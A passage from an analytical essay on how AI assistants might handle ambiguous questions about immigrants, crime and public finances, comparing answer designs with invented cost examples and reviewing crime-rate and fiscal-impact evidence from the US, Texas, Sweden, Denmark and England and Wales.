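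The high rate of wrong guesses is a poor guide to how often a model would misread real users. AmbigQA contributed 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings in total, and each reading got its own conversation. A model that always guesses the same reading of a question can therefore be right in at most 31% of conversations, which is about what GPT-5.4 managed without guidance. Real users aren't spread evenly over the readings. If nine in ten people who type a question mean the most obvious reading, a model that assumes it will be right for all but one of them.

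But the other one in ten are often the same people each time. One recurring mistake in the study was to choose the globally dominant reading, such as the US over the UK, when the user meant something else. Another was to ignore a stated cutoff such as "as of 2017". On immigration, these mistakes would give British readers American crime research and give readers who specified a year figures for the wrong one.

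### Assuming the likeliest context and saying so

Dutta and colleagues score a wrong assumption the same way whether or not the model announces it. They also leave out replies that cover several readings, treating each additional answer as another guess. So their results can't show whether an assistant should ask or state its assumption. OpenAI's guidance leans towards stating it.

The October 2025 Model Spec already contained most of this idea. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions "as appropriate" but not trivial ones. OpenAI also warns, in its guidance on tasks that a model carries out for a user, that constant requests for confirmation could train people to approve everything automatically. Similarly, people who must answer three questions about definitions before they get a crime figure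 might well start picking the first option.

The October 29, 2026 version adds more about using context. Infobae reports that in the job-offer example mentioned earlier, the model may openly assume that predictable working hours are the priority. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar case, in which a user who wants a marketing plan has already named the three restaurants in their group, so the model should use those names rather than ask again which business the plan is for. By the same reasoning, an assistant needn't ask someone who mentioned living in Leeds which country they mean. It can begin "In England and Wales" and let them object.

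The new text also explains what is wrong with leaving the assumption unstated. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI objects both to models that follow instructions only literally and to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The word "privately" matters most for immigration questions, because any answer about immigrants and crime has to assume a population and there is no neutral default. A reader who can see which population the assistant chose can ask for another.

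Mowshowitz takes the document to ask assistants to cover every reading of an ambiguous request, which is more practical for some conditions than for others. An assistant can't answer for every country, so it has to pick one, but it can easily cover two populations in one sentence: "Non-Germans made up 35.4% of suspects in Germany in 2024, and the narrower asylum-related group 8.8%." This spares the reader a question that many people couldn't answer, because someone who has never thought about the difference between foreign-born residents and foreign nationals doesn't have one of them in mind.

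All this describes what OpenAI wants. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 usually just guessed.

### An invented comparison of costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to do better than stating an assumption. Suppose an assistant answers for the likeliest country, and 30% of the people asking mean another one. A wrong answer that the reader takes for a right one carries a penalty of 1. Asking the user which country they mean always leads to the right answer, but carries a penalty of 0.2 for everyone. If the assistant states its assumption, a wrong guess carries a penalty of only 0.25, because most readers notice the country and ask again. The average penalty is therefore 0.3 for an unstated assumption, 0.2 for a question and 0.075 for a stated assumption.

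The expected cost per person is then:

- silent assumption: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- question: 0.2
- stated assumption: 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075

Asking which country the user means is better than silently guessing, and answering with a stated assumption is better than either. To see how far this ranking holds, one can vary the share of people who mean a country other than the one assumed.

| Share who mean another country | Silent assumption | Question | Stated assumption |
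|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.225 |

Guessing the country silently is better than asking as long as fewer than 20% of users mean a different one. Asking is better than stating an assumption only when more than 80% mean a different country. Since the assistant assumes the most likely country, it can be wrong that often only if users mean at least six different countries.

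The result depends much more on the 0.25, which assumes that readers notice the wrong country. Suppose the loss is 0.1 when a reader notices and asks again, and the full 1 when the reader doesn't notice. Then 0.25 corresponds to five readers in six noticing. At a 30% share, asking which country the reader means becomes the better choice if fewer than about 37% notice. Starting the first sentence with "In England and Wales" might get more readers than that to notice. A grey line under the answer saying that figures may vary by region probably wouldn't. Anyone who tests these designs should first measure what share of readers notice.

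The example has only one condition, while immigration questions have four. If each had a 30% chance of a mismatch, independently of the others, a silent guess would be wrong 76% of the time, but asking four questions would be 0.8 times as bad as a wrong answer, so asking would now be slightly worse than guessing silently. The example also assumes that people answer the question, when some will leave, and a search summary has to display something before anyone can reply. It treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although a wrong country matters little if both countries have similar figures. It assumes the assistant knows the chance of a mismatch, which in practice it would have to estimate. Finally, it counts only the effects on the person asking, but a screenshot of a wrong answer can mislead thousands of others who never had the chance to correct it, which makes silent guesses in particular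 more harmful.

### Where the four designs part

The choice between a short verdict, a question back, a stated assumption and a full context-specified answer depends on a few facts about immigration data and readers. The most important is how much the answer changes with the country, period, population and method. If studies of crime or public finances reached similar conclusions for most countries and groups, a wrong guess would do little harm and a short verdict would be enough.

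The designs also differ in how they handle uncertainty. A verdict has no room for a range, which is a loss if ranges inform people and an advantage if people take them for evasion. Google's overview blurred the distinction between facts and policy by bringing ethics into a legal question, and a separate line on policy helps only if an assistant can tell the two apart. If a design picks a default population, readers on one side may see the choice as slanted even when the assistant announces it.

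A full answer gives every reader more to read, but it helps only those whose context the assistant would have guessed wrong. In the invented example, an answer that covered every country people meant would eliminate wrong guesses. It would still be better than an answer that named and covered a single country only if the burden of the extra reading averaged less than 0.075 per reader.

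## How far the answer on crime changes with its conditions

Whether immigrants offend more or less than other residents depends on the country, so a short verdict on crime can mislead. Immigrants in the United States are in prison at well under half the rate of people born there, while Danish courts convict foreign citizens almost twice as often as Danish citizens. The population, period and method also matter, though some changes in them reverse the answer and others barely affect it.

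### American arrests and prisons

Most American crime records don't show whether someone is an immigrant or is in the country legally. Texas is the main exception. When police there arrest someone, the state sends the fingerprints to the federal Department of Homeland Security, which reports whether it has a record of that person as a legal or illegal immigrant. *Comparing crime rates between undocumented immigrants, legal immigrants, and native-born US citizens* (Light, He and Robey, 2020) combines those reports with the birthplace and citizenship that people gave at booking, then divides the arrests in each group by its estimated population.

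*Unauthorized Immigration, Crime, and Recidivism* (Light 2024), a detailed report on the study for the US Justice Department, gives yearly arrest rates for felonies, the more serious crimes, from 2012 to 2018. The rates were roughly 1,000 per 100,000 US-born citizens, 800 per 100,000 legal immigrants and 400 per 100,000 people without legal status. US-born citizens were arrested for violent crime at more than twice the rate of people without legal status, and for property crime at more than four times the rate. Although legal immigrants had a lower overall rate than US-born citizens, their rate for homicide was about the same and their rate for sexual assault was considerably higher.

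The number of people living in Texas without legal status is uncertain, so Light calculated how wrong the population estimate would have to be for the crime rates to be equal. The true number would have to be 45% of the estimate for violent crime and 23% for property crime. If the true number is higher than the estimate, the result is stronger, because a larger population means a lower crime rate. So if official estimates miss millions of illegal immigrants, as some people believe, their crime rate is even lower than those estimates imply.

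*Law-Abiding Immigrants* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2024) uses US census records to compare imprisonment rates among immigrant and US-born men aged 18 to 40 from 1870 onwards. The two groups had similar rates in 1870, and the immigrants' rate was slightly lower from 1880 to 1950. Around 1960 the gap widened, to about 300 per 100,000 for immigrants against 900 for US-born men. Immigrants are now 60% less likely to be in prison than US-born men, and 30% less likely than white US-born men. Deportation, which removes offenders from the data, is unlikely to explain the gap, because the relative decline is at least as large among immigrants who hold US citizenship and can't be deported.

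The answer for immigrants from Mexico and Central America depends on the comparison group. Since 1960 they have been less likely to be in prison than US-born men as a whole, but since 2005 they have been more likely to be in prison than white US-born men. Much of that excess comes from counting people in immigration detention as prisoners. When Abramitzky and colleagues left out areas with detention centres, the excess disappeared in 13 of the 14 most recent years.

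The latest US figures are for 2024 and cover adults aged 18 to 54. In *Illegal Immigrant Incarceration Rates, 2010–2024*, Nowrasteh and Landgrave (2026) estimated that 1,195 per 100,000 native-born Americans were in prison, compared with 674 per 100,000 people without legal status and 303 per 100,000 legal immigrants. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, published the paper. Census data don't record legal status, so Nowrasteh and Landgrave inferred it by ruling out anyone who, for example, was a citizen or had served in the armed forces. Under two alternative sets of rules, the rate for people without legal status rises to 759 or 957. It falls to 356 if people in immigration detention are excluded. These estimates vary widely, but all are below the rate for native-born Americans.

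In the United States, immigrants have a lower crime rate than the native-born as a whole in nearly every comparison. But these two sources give opposite answers on whether *illegal* immigrants commit more crime than *legal* ones. In Texas arrests, people without legal status have half the rate of legal immigrants, while in the national prison figures they have more than twice the rate. Immigration detention accounts for most of the difference in the prison data. Without it, the rates are 356 for people without legal status and 303 for legal immigrants. The rest may come from how Light and colleagues sorted people, which their critics question.

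### The dispute over the Texas data

The fingerprint check identifies only people whom immigration officials have dealt with before. Someone who crossed the border unseen has no record, so Texas files that person's arrest under "other/unknown", together with the native-born. Texas prisons later investigate some inmates and find more people without legal status. In an October 2022 report for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, Kennedy, Richwine and Camarota objected that Light and the Cato Institute had both left these people in the wrong category.

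In 2012, Texas had 3.0 homicide convictions per 100,000 residents. The rate for people without legal status was 2.7 if one counted only those identified at arrest, and 3.9 if one added those identified in prison. Because of the delay in identifying people in prison, rates for recent years look lower at first than they do later. For 2015, Cato first found a rate for people without legal status that was 8% below the state's. When Kennedy and colleagues requested the data for that year again in 2021, the rate was 20% above the state's. According to The Washington Times (2022), their figures showed a higher homicide rate for this group than for the state in all but one year from 2012 to 2019.

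Kennedy and colleagues found that people without legal status had lower conviction rates for robbery and drugs, and did not claim that they commit more crime overall. They called any figure for "all crimes" practically meaningless, because people with short sentences leave custody before anyone investigates their immigration status.

The Cato Institute's first objection, that the center had used a conveniently small estimate of the population, is weak. Richwine and Kennedy (2022), in *Continued Misuse of Texas Crime Data*, answered that the estimate came from the same organisation that Light and Cato's own earlier studies had relied on. With the Department of Homeland Security's larger estimate, the rate for 2012 would fall only from 3.9 to 3.6.

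The Cato Institute later gave a better reply, in a 2024 analysis that included the people identified in prison. It still found that people without legal status had a lower homicide conviction rate than the native-born from 2013 to 2022, at 2.2 per 100,000 people against 3.0. The rate for legal immigrants was 1.2. Cato also alleged that the center's data had counted some people twice. Richwine (2024), in *Cato's Brazenly False Claim About Our Illegal Immigrant Crime Research*, denied this and quoted an email in which a Texas official said that the two columns the center had added do not overlap.

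The state's own totals favour Cato, but not decisively. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Texas Criminal Illegal Noncitizen Data* (2020), which the department keeps updating, lists 614 homicide convictions for people identified at arrest between June 2011 and May 2026, and another 120 for people identified only in prison. The center was therefore right that the fingerprint check misses people, and that this matters for homicide, where the prison group adds about 20%, compared with less than 3% for all convictions. The combined total comes to about 49 homicide convictions a year, close to the 47 people a year in Cato's analysis. A rate of 3.9 per 100,000 in a population of around 1.6 million would produce about 62. This check is rough because the department's total covers the pandemic, when courts nearly stopped, and a recent period in which some arrests have not yet led to a verdict.

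The homicide result is also sensitive to small errors in classifying legal status, which neither side emphasises. Cato counted 472 convicted people without legal status and 7,109 native-born ones, but the second group is everyone classed as "other/unknown". If about 150 of those 7,109 people (2%) had no legal status, the two rates would be equal. The actual error may well be smaller, since people convicted of homicide spend long enough in prison for someone to check their status, but I don't expect any existing dataset to rule out an error of 2%.

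The broader felony result is much more robust. Light reran the figures, counting every non-citizen whom Homeland Security had not marked as legal as having no legal status. The group's rate rose to 761 per 100,000, still well below 1,046 for the US-born. This test misses people who falsely told the police that they were born in the US. But to close the original gap between rates of roughly 400 and 1,000, the people missed would have to account for about one and a half times as many arrests as the people identified. Texas prisons have so far identified another 11,000 people, compared with 335,000 identified at arrest.

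An assistant that searches for the Texas figures could also pick up the wrong homicide total. Further down the same official page, the department gives homicide convictions over these people's entire criminal careers, including the years before 2011. Those add up to 2,091 instead of 734.

### Sweden and Denmark

Swedish researchers can link police records to population registers, so they avoid much of the trouble in Texas. The government's crime research agency, Brå, counts people registered as suspects. The Local's *Why Sweden doesn't keep stats on ethnicity and crime* (2018) reports that in Brå's 2005 study, people born abroad were 2.5 times as likely to be suspects as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. Adjusting for age, gender, education and income lowered the ratio to 2.1. For people born in Sweden to two foreign-born parents, the unadjusted ratio was 2.0.

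Brå repeated the comparison in *Registered offending among persons of native and non-native background* (2021). The blog Travessa da Verdade (2026) quotes its suspect rates as 8.0% for the foreign-born, 10.2% for people born in Sweden to two foreign-born parents and 3.2% for those with two Swedish-born parents. If the blog copied them correctly, the ratio for the foreign-born is 2.5 again, but the ratio for immigrants' children is now 3.2. Age explains part of the children's higher ratio, as Brå notes that young people make up an especially large share of this group and are suspects far more often than older people. Surveys that ask Swedish teenagers about their own offences find smaller gaps, though the surveys mostly cover less serious offences.

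The Danish figures best show how much the definition of the population matters. *Notat om udlaendinges kriminalitet* (2026), by the free-market think tank CEPOS, uses official registers. It reports 621 convictions per 100,000 foreign citizens in 2022, 1.9 times the 331 per 100,000 Danish citizens. Convicted people in both groups averaged 1.2 convictions each, so the rates differ because a larger share of foreign citizens were convicted.

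That average combines two groups, one below the Danish rate and one above it. Danmarks Statistik, the national statistics office, publishes a crime index in which 100 is the figure for all men. In 2020 men of Danish origin with Danish citizenship scored 85, immigrant men with Western citizenship 61, and immigrant men with non-Western citizenship 178. So compared with men of Danish origin, the Western group was less likely to offend and the non-Western group about twice as likely. Immigrant men who had become Danish citizens scored 180, almost the same as the non-Western group. This is relevant to the earlier question of whether British nationality data mislead by counting naturalised immigrants as British. In Denmark, at least, counting them as Danish would attribute a good deal of crime by immigrants to natives.

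Age doesn't explain the Danish gap either. Integrationsbarometer, the government's site for tracking integration, publishes an age-corrected index of convictions under the penal code. In 2023 the index was 218 for immigrant men from the Middle East, North Africa, Pakistan and Turkey, 309 for the Danish-born sons of such immigrants, and 88 for men of Danish origin. The first two figures were higher in 2016, at 238 and 353.

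An index like this measures a group against everyone else, as a ministry reply published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, points out. It does not measure the level of crime, and over long periods the two can change very differently. Rockwool Fonden (2024), a Danish research foundation, followed refugees who arrived between 1985 and 2019. Later arrivals were clearly less likely to be convicted in the years after arrival, even when compared with earlier arrivals of the same age, sex and origin. But crime among people of Danish origin fell too, so "Do refugees commit less crime than they used to?" and "Do refugees commit less crime than Danes?" can have different answers.

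Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. Of the 19,425 men convicted under the Danish penal code in 2023, 13,746 were of Danish origin, according to the Danish justice ministry's *Kriminalitet og herkomst* (2025). Most of the convicted men were therefore of Danish origin, but that is not evidence against any of the ratios above.

### The ratios side by side

According to the Migration Observatory's most recent figures for England and Wales, non-citizens received about 13% of convictions and cautions in 2024 and made up about 12% of the population, a rate ratio of 1.1. The survey used for the population share probably undercounts non-citizens, as with the prison figures discussed earlier. If they were really 14% of the population (again an invented figure), the ratio would be 0.9. The German ratios are the rough ones from the first section, which use refugee counts that the German police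 consider unsuitable for the purpose.

| Place and year | Immigrant group | Compared with | Measure | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2012–2018 | Without legal status | US-born citizens | Felony arrests | 0.4 |
| Texas, 2012–2018 | Legal immigrants | US-born citizens | Felony arrests | 0.8 |
| Texas, 2012 | Without legal status, including those identified in prison | All residents | Homicide convictions | 1.3 |
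| Texas, 2013–2022 | Without legal status | Native-born | Homicide convictions | 0.7 |
| US, about 2020 | Foreign-born men aged 18–40 | US-born men | In prison | 0.4 |
| US, about 2020 | Foreign-born men aged 18–40 | White US-born men | In prison | 0.7 |
| US, 2024 | Without legal status, aged 18–54 | Native-born | In prison | 0.6 |
| US, 2024 | Legal immigrants, aged 18–54 | Native-born | In prison | 0.3 |
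| Sweden, 2005 study | Foreign-born | Two Swedish-born parents | Suspects | 2.5 (2.1 adjusted) |
| Sweden, 2021 study | Born in Sweden, two foreign-born parents | Two Swedish-born parents | Suspects | 3.2 |
| Denmark, 2022 | Foreign citizens | Danish citizens | Convictions | 1.9 |
| Denmark, 2020 | Immigrant men, Western citizenship | Danish men of Danish origin | Crime index | 0.7 |
| Denmark, 2020 | Immigrant men, non-Western citizenship | Danish men of Danish origin | Crime index | 2.1 |
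| Denmark, 2023 | Immigrant men from the Middle East, North Africa, Pakistan and Turkey | Men of Danish origin | Penal-code convictions, age-corrected | 2.5 |
| Germany, 2017 | Asylum-related group | Whole population | Suspects | About 4.5 |
| Germany, 2024 | Asylum-related group | Whole population | Suspects | About 2.4 |
| England and Wales, 2024 | Non-citizens | Citizens | Convictions and cautions | 1.1 (0.9 with a larger population) |

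The rows can't be ranked against each other because they measure different stages of the justice system, from suspects in Sweden to prisoners in the US, and use different comparison groups. But the choice of measure probably doesn't explain why the US and Scandinavian results point in opposite directions. In the US, immigrants have lower rates of arrest, conviction and imprisonment than the comparison group, apart from the disputed homicide figures and a few particular offences. In Scandinavia, they are more likely to be both suspected and convicted.

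### What adjusting for age does

A difference in age alone can give immigrants and natives different crime rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that young people commit 40 offences per 1,000 people and older people commit 10, whether they are immigrants or natives. If 60% of immigrants are young, compared with 30% of natives, then immigrants commit 28 offences per 1,000 people and natives commit 19.

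The *crude* rate is the rate for the whole group as it is:

- immigrants: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 per 1,000
- natives: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 per 1,000

The crude ratio is 28/19, or about 1.5, although an immigrant of any age is as likely to offend as a native of the same age. *Age standardisation* removes the effect of the age mix by applying each group's age-specific rates to the same population. With the natives' age mix, the immigrants' rate would be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19, and the ratio would be 1.

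Adjusting for age can also reverse the answer. If immigrants offended a quarter less than natives at every age, with rates of 30 and 7.5, their crude rate would be 21, still above the natives' 19, but their age-standardised ratio would be 0.75. The prison figures for non-citizens in England and Wales, discussed earlier, show much the same pattern.

The result can also depend on whose ages are used as the standard. Suppose that young immigrants offend less than young natives (30 against 40) but older immigrants offend more than older natives (15 against 10). With the natives' ages (30% young), the ratio of immigrant to native offending is 19.5/19, or 1.03. With the immigrants' ages (60% young), it is 24/28, or 0.86. Both calculations are correct. When the gap changes direction with age, a single standardised ratio doesn't show it, and an assistant would do better to give separate figures for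 the young and the old.

As with the prison shares, the right ratio depends on the question. The crude ratio is the one to use for planning police work. Testing whether something about immigrants themselves makes them offend requires a ratio adjusted at least for age. The age-adjusted ratio is also a better guide to the future, since today's young immigrants will be middle-aged in twenty years.

Adjusting for income or education is more debatable than adjusting for age, because migration can itself make someone poor, for instance if employers don't recognise a foreign degree. Brå's income-adjusted ratio compares immigrants with equally poor Swedes, so it leaves out crime that results from immigrants being poor in Sweden. That suits someone asking whether origin matters apart from poverty, but not someone asking how immigration has affected crime in Sweden. Adjustment doesn't always bring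 the ratio closer to 1. In the US, immigrants as a group have less education than the native-born, so when Abramitzky and colleagues adjusted for education, the gap in the immigrants' favour grew.

### Why a town's crime rate is a separate question

Many people who ask about immigrants and crime want to know whether immigration makes their town more dangerous. The ratios above don't measure this, because they compare groups of people. The question is about an *area effect*, which is the change in a place's crime rate when more immigrants arrive, whoever commits the crimes.

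An invented town of 100,000 people has 10,000 immigrants. Natives commit 20 offences per 1,000 people a year and immigrants commit 10, so the town has 1,900 offences a year, or 19 per 1,000. If another 2,000 immigrants arrive and offend at the same rate as the first 10,000, crime rises to 1,920 offences, but each resident is slightly safer because the rate falls to 18.8 per 1,000. The Texas Department of Public Safety presents its counts as a measure of added crime, describing the offences as crimes that "should not have occurred", and explicitly takes no view on whether illegal immigrants offend more than others.

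The change in the rate is also small, about 1%. If immigrants offended at twice the native rate, the same arrivals would raise the town's rate from 22.0 to 22.4, less than 2%. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide either change. Nowrasteh and Landgrave argue that in real places, too, the difference in offending would have to be extremely large, or immigrants a significant share of the population, to noticeably affect local crime rates.

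This weakens some of the evidence people cite in the immigrants' favour. Secure Communities, the federal programme behind the fingerprint checks, greatly increased deportations but had no discernible effect on crime rates. Light finds this unsurprising, because removing people with low crime rates is unlikely to make anyone safer. That may be true, but removing a small group with a fairly high crime rate might also have had no discernible effect.

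Immigration can also change how much crime other people commit. If locals attack an asylum hostel, the town's crime rate rises even though no immigrant has committed a crime. New residents may deter burglars by making empty streets busier, or compete for jobs with young natives who then turn to theft. In their review of research on local crime rates, Abramitzky and colleagues report that a number of studies, mostly using European data, find that recent waves of immigrants raised crime, while others, including those using American data, find no effect. They suggest that if immigrants in the United States offend less and yet crime doesn't fall where they settle, other groups may be offending more, perhaps because the population has grown or become more diverse. Another possible explanation, based on the arithmetic for the invented town, is that the expected fall is too small to detect.

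The British estimates quoted earlier, in which property crime rose with the share of asylum seekers and fell with the share of eastern Europeans, also measure effects on crime in an area. An assistant should not present them as estimates of how often asylum seekers steal.

### Which conditions reverse the answer

How much a condition matters depends mainly on how far the ratio is from 1. In the US, the ratio for immigrants as a whole is about 0.4, and no plausible change to the age adjustment or population estimate raises it above 1. It does vary by legal status, from about 0.3 to 0.6 in the 2024 prison figures, which is enough to mention under the rule proposed earlier. In Denmark, the ratio for immigrants from the Middle East and nearby countries is 2.5 after age correction, and choosing a different recent year does not bring it below 1.

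The answer on crime reverses most sharply between countries, and the country is also the condition an assistant is most likely to guess wrong for someone outside the US. Within Denmark, the answer reverses depending on which immigrants are counted, so a single figure for "immigrants" describes neither the German engineer nor the Syrian refugee. In the US, it can reverse with the comparison group, since Mexican and Central American men rank below US-born men overall but above US-born white men.

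Changing the period by a few years usually affects only the size of the difference in crime rates, even when the change is as large as Germany's fall from 4.5 to 2.4. Over several generations, the direction can change too. Mexican and Central American men had higher imprisonment rates than US-born men before 1960 and have had lower ones since. An earlier version of *Law-Abiding Immigrants*, with data starting in 1850, also found that immigrants had higher rates than white US-born men before 1870.

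The choice of method matters most where the ratio is close to 1 or the offence is rare. For homicide in Texas, the classification of about 15 people a year determines whether the ratio is above or below 1. In England and Wales, nearly every choice of method can put non-citizens slightly above or slightly below citizens, including age adjustment, the population estimate and whether convictions or prisoners are counted. For sexual offences, the shares given earlier give a ratio of 1.3 for convictions and cautions and 0.8 for prisoners. An assistant should tell a British reader who asks about crime in general that the rates are about the same, but if the question is about sexual offences, it should say which of these two measures it has used.

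## How far the answer on public finances changes with its conditions

The direction of the answer on crime mostly depends on the country, but on public finances it can differ even for the same people in the same country. In August 2024 the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal (2024) cited a finding that recent immigrants would lower the US deficit by nearly $1 trillion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget estimates for Congress, had published the finding in *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy*. The following June the Republican Jodey Arrington said that a new report by the same agency confirmed what the surge had cost taxpayers, according to the House Budget Committee's *Chairman Arrington Responds to CBO Report on Net Cost of Illegal Immigration* (2025). Both politicians were describing largely the same immigrants, but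 Jayapal's figure was for the federal budget and Arrington's was for state and local governments.

### The sum behind the estimates

A *net fiscal contribution* is the taxes that a person or group pays minus the public spending that an analyst assigns to them. For a single year it is:

net contribution = T − B − a × G

T stands for taxes and B for the cost of benefits and services, such as pensions, health care and schooling. G is an equal share of *shared costs*, such as defence, which a government pays for everybody at once. The analyst chooses *a*, the fraction of G assigned to an immigrant, from 0 (none) to 1 (the full share).

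A lifetime estimate adds up the yearly balances:

lifetime net contribution = sum over all years t of (T<sub>t</sub> − B<sub>t</sub> − a × G<sub>t</sub>) / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

Here *t* is the number of years since arrival and *r* is the *discount rate*, which makes money due later count for less than money due now. A full model also has to allow for people who leave the country or die.

In an invented example, an immigrant pays 14,000 in taxes in a year and uses benefits and services worth 9,000, in a country where shared costs average 8,000 per person. If the analyst leaves out shared costs, the balance is 14,000 − 9,000 = +5,000. If the analyst assigns them in full, it is 14,000 − 9,000 − 8,000 = −3,000. The balance is zero if the analyst assigns 62.5% of them (*a* = 0.625). The immigrant's earnings, taxes and benefits are the same in all three cases, and only the share of costs assigned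 differs.

### Who pays for defence

The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) remains the clearest demonstration of how much the treatment of shared costs matters, though its figures are now mostly of historical interest. Its panel calculated what American governments at all levels spent on immigrants and their dependent children in 2013, and what they collected from them. When the panel assigned the group an equal portion of shared costs, the group's shortfall was $279 billion, or 22.4% of the combined deficit, although the group made up 17.6% of the population. When the panel assigned it none of those costs, the group accounted for less than 4% of the deficit, or under $50 billion, so more than four fifths of the $279 billion came from the assumption about shared costs.

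In *New Findings on the Fiscal Impact of Immigration in the United States*, the Dallas Fed economist Pia Orrenius called the assumption about which costs to assign to immigrants pivotal. Their fiscal impact is negative in both the short and long run if they are assigned the average cost, but positive in the long run if they are assigned only the extra cost they cause.

Both versions are legitimate because they answer different questions. A government deciding whether to admit another thousand people will pay the same for its navy whether or not it admits them, so *a* should be close to 0. Someone asking whether immigrants' taxes cover a full resident's share of public spending has reason to set it at 1. Interest on government debt is a harder case because new arrivals had no part in the deficits that created the debt. The National Academies left this interest out of some of their eight scenarios.

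The panel also warned that zero becomes less plausible when large numbers arrive over many years. That warning is relevant to a February 2026 Cato Institute paper, which covers every immigrant in the US from 1994 to 2023 and sets *a* at 0. It found that immigrants paid $24.2 trillion in taxes and cost governments $13.6 trillion, a surplus of $10.6 trillion. Cato adds $3.9 trillion for interest that governments saved by borrowing less, which brings its headline figure to $14.5 trillion.

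Cato argues that the military and the space programme would cost the same if the population changed by a million. That is surely right for a million people, but it is much less obvious for the more than 40 million immigrants in its calculations.

A rough calculation from Cato's figures shows that assigning immigrants an equal share of shared costs would remove most of Cato's surplus but wouldn't by itself reverse it. Immigrants used between 18% and 25% less in benefits and services per person than the average resident. If they had used the average amount, it would have cost about $17 trillion. Shared costs made up 29% of public spending, or about 40 cents for every dollar of other spending, so immigrants' equal share would be about $7 trillion. Subtracting that share would leave a surplus of about $3.5 trillion before interest.

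### One year, ten years or a lifetime

A one-year balance depends heavily on how old people are in that year. The National Academies found that American-born adults with immigrant parents had, on average, a better balance at a given age than either immigrants or people with American-born parents. Yet over 1994–2013, the group's balance was considerably worse than that of people with American-born parents. This was entirely because of its age mix, as many members were already retired when the period began.

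Lifetime estimates deal with age but depend on a discount rate. Suppose the invented immigrant arrives at 25, has a balance of +5,000 in each of 40 working years, then costs 15,000 in each of 20 years of retirement. (Shared costs are left out.)

| Discount rate | Value of working years | Value of retirement | Lifetime balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +200,000 | −300,000 | −100,000 |
| 1% | +164,200 | −181,800 | −17,600 |
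| 3% | +115,600 | −68,400 | +47,200 |

A higher discount rate raises this immigrant's estimated net contribution because the taxes come before the pension. An estimate that stopped after ten years would show a gain at any of these rates. For a child, a higher rate lowers the estimate because the schooling comes decades before the taxes.

The Danish finance ministry's *Fremskrivning af indvandreres nettobidrag til de offentlige finanser* (2018) projects net contributions to public finances over people's lives and sensibly includes an appendix that repeats the calculations under different discount factors. *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration (2025 Update)*, Di Martino's 2025 report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, instead gives results over 10 and 30 years in nominal dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. A dollar of pension in 2055 therefore counts as much as a dollar of tax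 today, although it will buy much less.

The number of years an estimate covers helps explain the widest disagreement about the recent surge in immigration to the US. The Congressional Budget Office projected that 8.7 million additional people, most of whom entered illegally or with temporary permission, would lower federal deficits by $0.9 trillion between 2024 and 2034. Di Martino (2024), in *The Lifetime Fiscal Impact of Immigrants*, estimated that the same 8.7 million would cost $1.15 trillion over their lifetimes. The first estimate works out to a gain of about $100,000 per person, and the second to a loss of about $130,000.

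Both results could be true, since most of the surge population is of working age now and will be old later. But if Di Martino accepted the federal estimate for the first decade, the later decades would have to show a net loss of about $2 trillion. It seems more likely that the two estimates also differ for the early years, because the federal one leaves out most of the cost of schools.

Cato tried to answer the objection about age by following one group, the immigrants who arrived from 1990 to 1993. Their balance over the next thirty years was +$1.7 trillion and was still positive at the end, so a steady supply of new young workers can't have produced the whole surplus. The result doesn't settle the balance over a lifetime, because someone who came at 25 in 1992 was only 56 in 2023. Cato accepts that the group will eventually take out more each year than it pays in, but expects the earlier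 surplus to outweigh those later deficits.

### Whether the children count

If the invented immigrant has one child at a state school that costs 10,000 a year, the balance falls from +5,000 to −5,000. If the child was born in the country and is a citizen, whether to include that 10,000 depends on the definition used.

The National Academies include such children in long-run projections because their costs and taxes would not have arisen if their parents had stayed abroad. Cato Institute researchers leave them out of the main figure. They argue that the children are Americans, that Congress can't cut their benefits without cutting everyone else's, and that an analyst who counts children has no clear reason to exclude grandchildren.

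Those are fair points, but they fit badly with Cato's treatment of defence. Cato reasons that governments would have saved nothing on defence if the immigrants had never come. By the same test, governments would have saved the cost of the children's schooling. Cato also publishes a figure that includes immigrants' American-born children, both young and grown up. That figure is $7.9 trillion, or nearly $6 trillion before interest savings, and it fits the paper's reasoning better than the headline figure does.

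Including the children and assigning shared costs in full would turn Cato's surplus into a shortfall. The immigrants' own share of those costs, about $7 trillion by the rough calculation above, exceeds the combined surplus of nearly $6 trillion, and the children's share would add to it. These two changes roughly explain the National Academies' larger shortfall for 2013. The $14.5 trillion surplus and the $279 billion annual shortfall are therefore less contradictory than they look.

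Immigration's effect on public finances improves over a longer period, when immigrants' American-born children are counted. The second generation in the US is better educated and earns more than either immigrants or other Americans. Cato calculates that this group's fiscal balance, at the age when it peaks, is almost double that of Americans without immigrant parents. The second generation is still young, with a median age of 19.

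This isn't true everywhere. *The Long-Term Fiscal Impact of Immigrants in the Netherlands* (van de Beek, Hartog and colleagues, 2024) found that immigrants' children there had similar test scores at age 12 to native children of the same social background, and reached similar levels of education to natives with the same scores. But they earned less than natives with the same education, so their net fiscal contributions were lower too. An assistant that applied the American finding about the second generation to a Dutch question would make the same kind of mistake as Google did with the German crime figures.

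### Which government's budget

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the federal effect of the surge by comparing its forecast with a scenario in which only 200,000 such immigrants arrived each year. The surge added $1.2 trillion to revenues and $0.3 trillion to spending on benefits and interest. Of the $0.9 trillion gain, the office attributed $611 billion to taxes paid by the immigrants minus benefits for them and their children, and the other $285 billion to changes in the wider economy, such as higher productivity among other workers.

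These figures leave out *discretionary spending*, which Congress sets each year and which includes defence. If the parts of it that depend on population grew in proportion, they would cost another $0.2 trillion. The figures also leave out state and local governments.

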